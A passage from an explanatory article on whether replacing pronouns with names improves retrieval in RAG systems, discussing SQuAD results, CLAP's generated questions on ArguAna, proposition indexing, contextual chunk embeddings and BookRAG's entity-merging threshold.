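The SQuAD gains are suspiciously large. Pronouns alone are unlikely to have lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score by 40 points, or to have made Llama's 8B model do worse than its 3B model. F1 penalises extra words, so the rewritten passages may have raised scores partly by leading some models to give shorter answers. The paper concludes that smaller models tend to benefit more, but on SQuAD the larger Llama and Qwen models gained more than the smaller ones.

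Replacing pronouns may matter more if the system then generates other text from the passage. In *CLAP*, Xu, Xu and Yuan (2025) had a model cut passages into subtopics, replace the pronouns and write several questions that each piece could answer. A search compares the user's query with these questions. From note 3 as it stands, a model might write "What did she become?", which nobody would search for. With the name filled in, it could write "What did Mara Lind become?"

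The table shows nDCG for the top ten results, out of 100, on ArguAna.

| What the search compares with the query | Pronouns left in | Pronouns replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passages | 50.15 | – |
| Pieces of passages | 35.77 | 36.33 |
| Questions generated from the pieces | 35.72 | 54.61 |

Replacing pronouns added less than a point when the search compared the pieces directly, but 19 points when it used the generated questions. Combining those questions with the original passages raised the score to 58.11. The full method also did well on financial questions, which are closer to lookup, but Xu and colleagues tested the effect of replacing pronouns only on ArguAna, with one small embedding model. ArguAna's queries are whole arguments averaging 193 words, so the result may not apply to short factual questions. The method also makes the index 20 to 32 times larger.

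A more thorough approach rewrites a text as very short statements that each make sense alone. The survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) reports that searching these statements consistently beat searching passages or sentences on four question sets, including Natural Questions and SQuAD. The rewriting also changes the size of the chunks, so the gain can't be credited to replacing pronouns alone.

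Another option is to keep each chunk's wording but let the surrounding text influence its embedding. The embedding for note 3 could then reflect the mention of Mara Lind in note 2. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) found that this improved searches across six collections by an average of 4.2% when the chunks were sentences and 0.1% when they were paragraphs. But for finding a passage within one long book, it made results 5.4% worse with sentences and 10.8% worse with paragraphs. Perhaps including the surrounding text made the embeddings of chunks from the same book too similar.

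### What a wrong link costs

A model that replaces pronouns will sometimes choose the wrong name. If it wrote that Alder's finance director became Cedar's chair, a search for Mara Lind would miss the passage, and a search for the finance director would find a false statement. Leaving "she" in place at least shows the reader that the name is missing. Xu and colleagues warn that such errors can carry through to the generated questions, and Jang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o-mini may interpret references differently from people. Neither study measures how many wrong answers result. CLAP limits the damage by using the rewritten text only to rank the original passages.

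The evidence on how missed links affect performance is better. When BookRAG merged entities only if their names were identical, so that "LLM" and "Large Language Model" stayed separate, it scored 3.7 points lower on MMLongBench and 6.3 lower on Qasper. In the full system, a reranker scores how well each new entity matches the most similar existing ones, and BookRAG checks for a sharp drop in the scores. With its threshold of 0.6, scores of 0.95, 0.30 and 0.28 indicate one match, because 0.30 is less than 60% of 0.95. Scores of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.15 fall gradually, so the system treats the entity as new.

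This rule can also create wrong links. If the scores were 0.20, 0.05 and 0.04, the best match would be poor, but the drop after it would be sharp, so the published algorithm would merge the two entities without asking a language model to check. Wang and colleagues report that merging left the graph with 12% fewer entities and made it over 20% denser. They take this as a sign of quality, but wrong merges would also reduce the number of entities and make the graph denser.
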